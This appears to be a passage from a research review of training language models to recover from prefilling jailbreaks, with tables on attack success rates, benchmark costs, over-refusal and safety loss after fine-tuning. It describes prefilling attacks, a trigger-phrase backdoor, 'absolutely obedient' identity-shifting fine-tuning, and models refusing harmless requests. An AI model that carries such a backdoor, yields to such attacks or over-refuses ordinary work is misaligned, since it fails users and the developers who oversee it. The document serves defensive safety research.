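Qi's exact recipe has been tested only on models from 2023 and 2024, but newer models still have the weakness it addresses. Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, refused fewer than 10% of AdvBench requests after a 25-token prefix. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025 that still accepted prefilled text, refused fewer than 25% after a 100-token prefix. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models and eight commercial ones including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also singles out user-supplied response prefixes as a risk in commercial services.

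Some newer models resist prefilling much better even without extra training. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), prefilling succeeded 6.74% of the time against Qwen3-4B-Instruct before any extra training, and 1.86% after training with a method other than recovery examples. Recovery examples would have little room to lower the success rate on that model, at least at the prefix lengths tested.

A defence that works on some models can leave others exposed to prefilling. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that does not use harmful prefixes. Across five models and prefixes of five to 25 tokens, the method cut the average success rate of prefilling attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but attacks on Llama-3-8B still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that some models may need training explicitly against prefilling.

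Researchers have applied the idea to reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) introduced RECAP, which starts the model's reasoning with a flawed passage from another model. The passage supports complying if the request is harmful and refusing if it is harmless. The model gets a high reward only if it overrides the passage and answers properly. This exposes the model to harmful openings that ordinary reinforcement learning almost never samples, and also trains it to recover from excessive caution.

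*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) applies RECAP's flawed openings to half of its training data. For harmful requests, each opening is a fixed sentence followed by 100 tokens from a small reasoning model. The researchers generate their test openings the same way, so good results on that test would not show that the model can recover from harmful reasoning written by a different model or a person.

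## What the training costs in usefulness, and what further fine-tuning undoes

Recovery training barely changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on standard benchmarks, but it probably made the model refuse more harmless requests. The protection can also be lost quickly. Fifty steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of it from a recovery-trained Gemma-2 model.

### Six benchmarks, before and after

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues compared the initial and augmented models on six tests of general ability.

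| Benchmark | Task | Initial model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended instructions | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice academic questions | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 11.7% | 11.5% |

The largest change is a fall of 2.3 points on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The fall is small, but it is probably real because the reported spread is only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

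The fall is harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues used version 1.0 of the benchmark without length control, which adjusts for judge models preferring longer answers, so a model whose answers had only become shorter would lose some comparisons. Both models also ran with Meta's safety system prompt, which generally lowers win rates, and the gap might be larger or smaller without it.

The MATH and HumanEval scores are poor measures of damage because the initial model already failed most of the problems. It solved only 3.6% of the MATH problems, so losing a tenth of its mathematical ability would have lowered its score to about 3.2%. The table shows that drop, but a difference of 0.4 points could also be chance. On HumanEval, the initial model solved about 19 of 164 problems, and the score fell by 0.2 points, which is less than one problem.

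Scores on MMLU, BBH and GSM8K had more room to fall. Even on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%, the initial model scored 21 points above chance. None of the three fell by more than 0.3 points, which is better evidence that the model kept its knowledge and reasoning.

### The price of more protection

Qi and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval on the models they trained with other values of C (the maximum length of a training prefix) and p (how often a prefix appears).

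| Training | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 51.8% |
| C = 5, p = 0.5 | 50.9% |
| C = 25, p = 0.5 | 50.7% |
| C = 50, p = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| C = 100, p = 0.25 | 51.2% |
| C = 100, p = 0.5 | 49.5% |
| C = 100, p = 0.75 | 49.0% |
| C = 100, p = 1.0 | 48.7% |

Raising C from 5 to 100 lowered the usefulness score by 1.4 points, and raising p from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered it by 2.5. The model with C = 5 had already lost 0.9 points while gaining little protection against long prefixes, so some of the loss may come from the extra training itself rather than from the added depth.

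The model trained with C = 100 and p = 0.25 resisted 160-token prefixes as well as the one trained with C = 50 and p = 0.5, and its AlpacaEval score was 1.1 points higher. Using fewer but longer prefixes might preserve more usefulness, though this is only one comparison and the differences are small.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

None of the six benchmarks tests over-refusal. A model could keep all its scores and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". XSTest collects safe prompts that contain such sensitive keywords.

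Zhang and colleagues tested the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B model on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. It refused 12.8% of them, while Google's released version refused 14.0%, a difference of about three prompts. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the two models' refusal rates differed by at most half a percentage point.

Yet in the text of the same paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training "substantially increases over-refusal", often to double-digit rates. The Gemma-2 figures do not support this. They tested recovery training only on Gemma-2 and Llama-2, so the claim must rest on Llama-2. They report higher over-refusal for that model but show it only as curves, without stating a figure, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

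In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Zimo Qi (not Xiangyu Qi) and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the model on the original safety data and ordinary requests from Alpaca, then repeated the training with ordinary requests matched to the harmful ones instead. They counted refusals by searching for set phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using phrase matching to measure over-refusal, citing a check on XSTest where its results came close to the judgements of three human annotators.

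| Harmless requests | Refused before training | After training with Alpaca | After training with matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general conversation) | 7.8% | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 51.2% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.3% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 4.9% | 99.9% | 55.3% |

The OR-Bench starting figure is odd, because a model that refuses 56% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests should also refuse many in a set chosen to be difficult. The other rows still show a large rise after training with Alpaca.

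We can't assume that the augmented model's refusals rose as much. A model that refused half of GSM8K's problems would lose about half its score if the refusals were random, whereas the augmented model's score fell only from 25.5% to 25.2%. The training also differed in an important way, because Xue and colleagues included the prefix in the loss, which makes the unwanted opening more likely. They also describe their prefixes as brief and affirmative, not as long stretches of a harmful answer. Their result is better read as a warning that a close variant of the method can make a model refuse far too much.

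They trace the problem to harmless wording in the harmful training requests. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request and keep the rest. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 22.2% of these harmless versions before training. It refused 94.7% after training on the safety data alone, and 66.9% with Alpaca mixed in at α = 0.2, the balance in the original recipe.

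Ordinary requests therefore reduced over-refusal but fell far short of preventing it. Alpaca's requests seldom resemble harmful ones, so they give the model little practice at telling the two apart. The matched requests in the last column of the table are harmless versions of harmful requests, which Xue and colleagues paired with helpful answers. About 250 of them reduced over-refusal more than roughly 22,000 Alpaca requests did. They also made the model slightly less safe, with prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI succeeding 5.8% of the time instead of 3.3%, compared with 62.4% before any training. The original recipe could also use matched requests as its utility anchor.

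### Fine-tuning the augmented model

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task changes the parameters that its safety behaviour depends on. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the initial and augmented models on six datasets, then tested the resulting models on the HEx-PHI requests without any harmful prefix.

Three of the datasets were attacks. The first contained 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The second, called identity shifting, trained the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and begin every answer by agreeing. The third planted a backdoor by pairing 100 harmful requests with refusals and another 100, each containing a trigger phrase, with harmful answers. The resulting model appears safe until someone types the phrase. The other three datasets taught ordinary tasks: summarising conversations (Samsum), writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and solving word problems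 (GSM8K).

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, initial model | ASR, augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the augmented model is slightly more durable but still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. An attacker with 100 harmful examples could still get clearly harmful answers to about 182 of the 330 requests. The backdoor is worse because a tester who did not know the trigger would see an attack success rate (ASR) of only 3.9%.

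This kind of attack also takes only a few training steps. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the initial model's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the augmented model stayed much safer than the initial model and learned the new tasks about equally well. On GSM8K, for example, it reached 42.0% accuracy, and the initial model reached 41.7%.

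Qi and colleagues suggest a reason why fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns a high probability to beginning an ordinary answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start directly with a summary or a query. This mismatch produces very large gradients at the first few tokens, where the model's refusals also begin. In the runs they examined, ten steps of fine-tuning on Samsum raised the initial model's ASR to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%.

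If most of the damage happens in the first steps, making those steps smaller should prevent it. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called warmup, the initial model's ASR was only 3.8% after fine-tuning on Samsum and 3.3% after SQL Create Context. For ordinary data, this small change to the training schedule gave most of the benefit of recovery training. Warmup gave no protection against fine-tuning on the harmful examples, which left the initial model with an ASR of 89.4%.

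Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning loss that strongly restricts how much the first five tokens of a response can change. With this loss and warmup, the initial model's attack success rate was 4.6% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Combining the loss with recovery training gave no consistent further improvement.

### Losing the ability to recover

Zhang and colleagues found the recovery behavior much less durable. After they fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B model on Alpaca for 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefix fell from 90% to 10%.

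This is consistent with the low attack success rates after fine-tuning on Samsum and SQL Create Context, because the two studies measured different abilities. Qi and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, which a model can refuse even if it can no longer recover from a harmful prefix. They did not report prefilling attacks on the augmented model after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it could still recover from such a prefix.

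The choice of data may also matter. Samsum and SQL Create Context each teach one narrow task, while Alpaca pairs many kinds of instructions with direct answers, which gives the model general practice in complying.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca can also damage a model's response to plain requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models extra safety training on 256 examples, which lowered their ASR on HEx-PHI to 0%. The original set of triplets was the same size, but these examples may have been plain refusals without harmful prefixes. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples.

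| Model | Extra safety training | ASR before Alpaca | ASR after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 0% | 72.4% |

After fine-tuning, both models were less safe with the extra training than without it, so a perfect score before fine-tuning did not predict whether the safety would last. But the fine-tuning was unusually harsh. Its learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, and it cut the safety-trained Llama model's MMLU score from 66.5% to 52.5%. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, the ASR after the same 100 examples was 24.5% for the safety-trained Llama model and 0.1% for the Qwen model.

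Fine-tuning seems to reduce a model's tendency to refuse more than its ability to recognise harm. Zhang and colleagues found that their classifier, which reads the model's internal state, still flagged over 99% of harmful responses after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples after fine-tuning on 5,000. A developer can therefore repair ordinary refusals with a few safety examples after each round of fine-tuning, but would also need to run prefilling attacks to find out whether the repair had restored recovery from a harmful opening.
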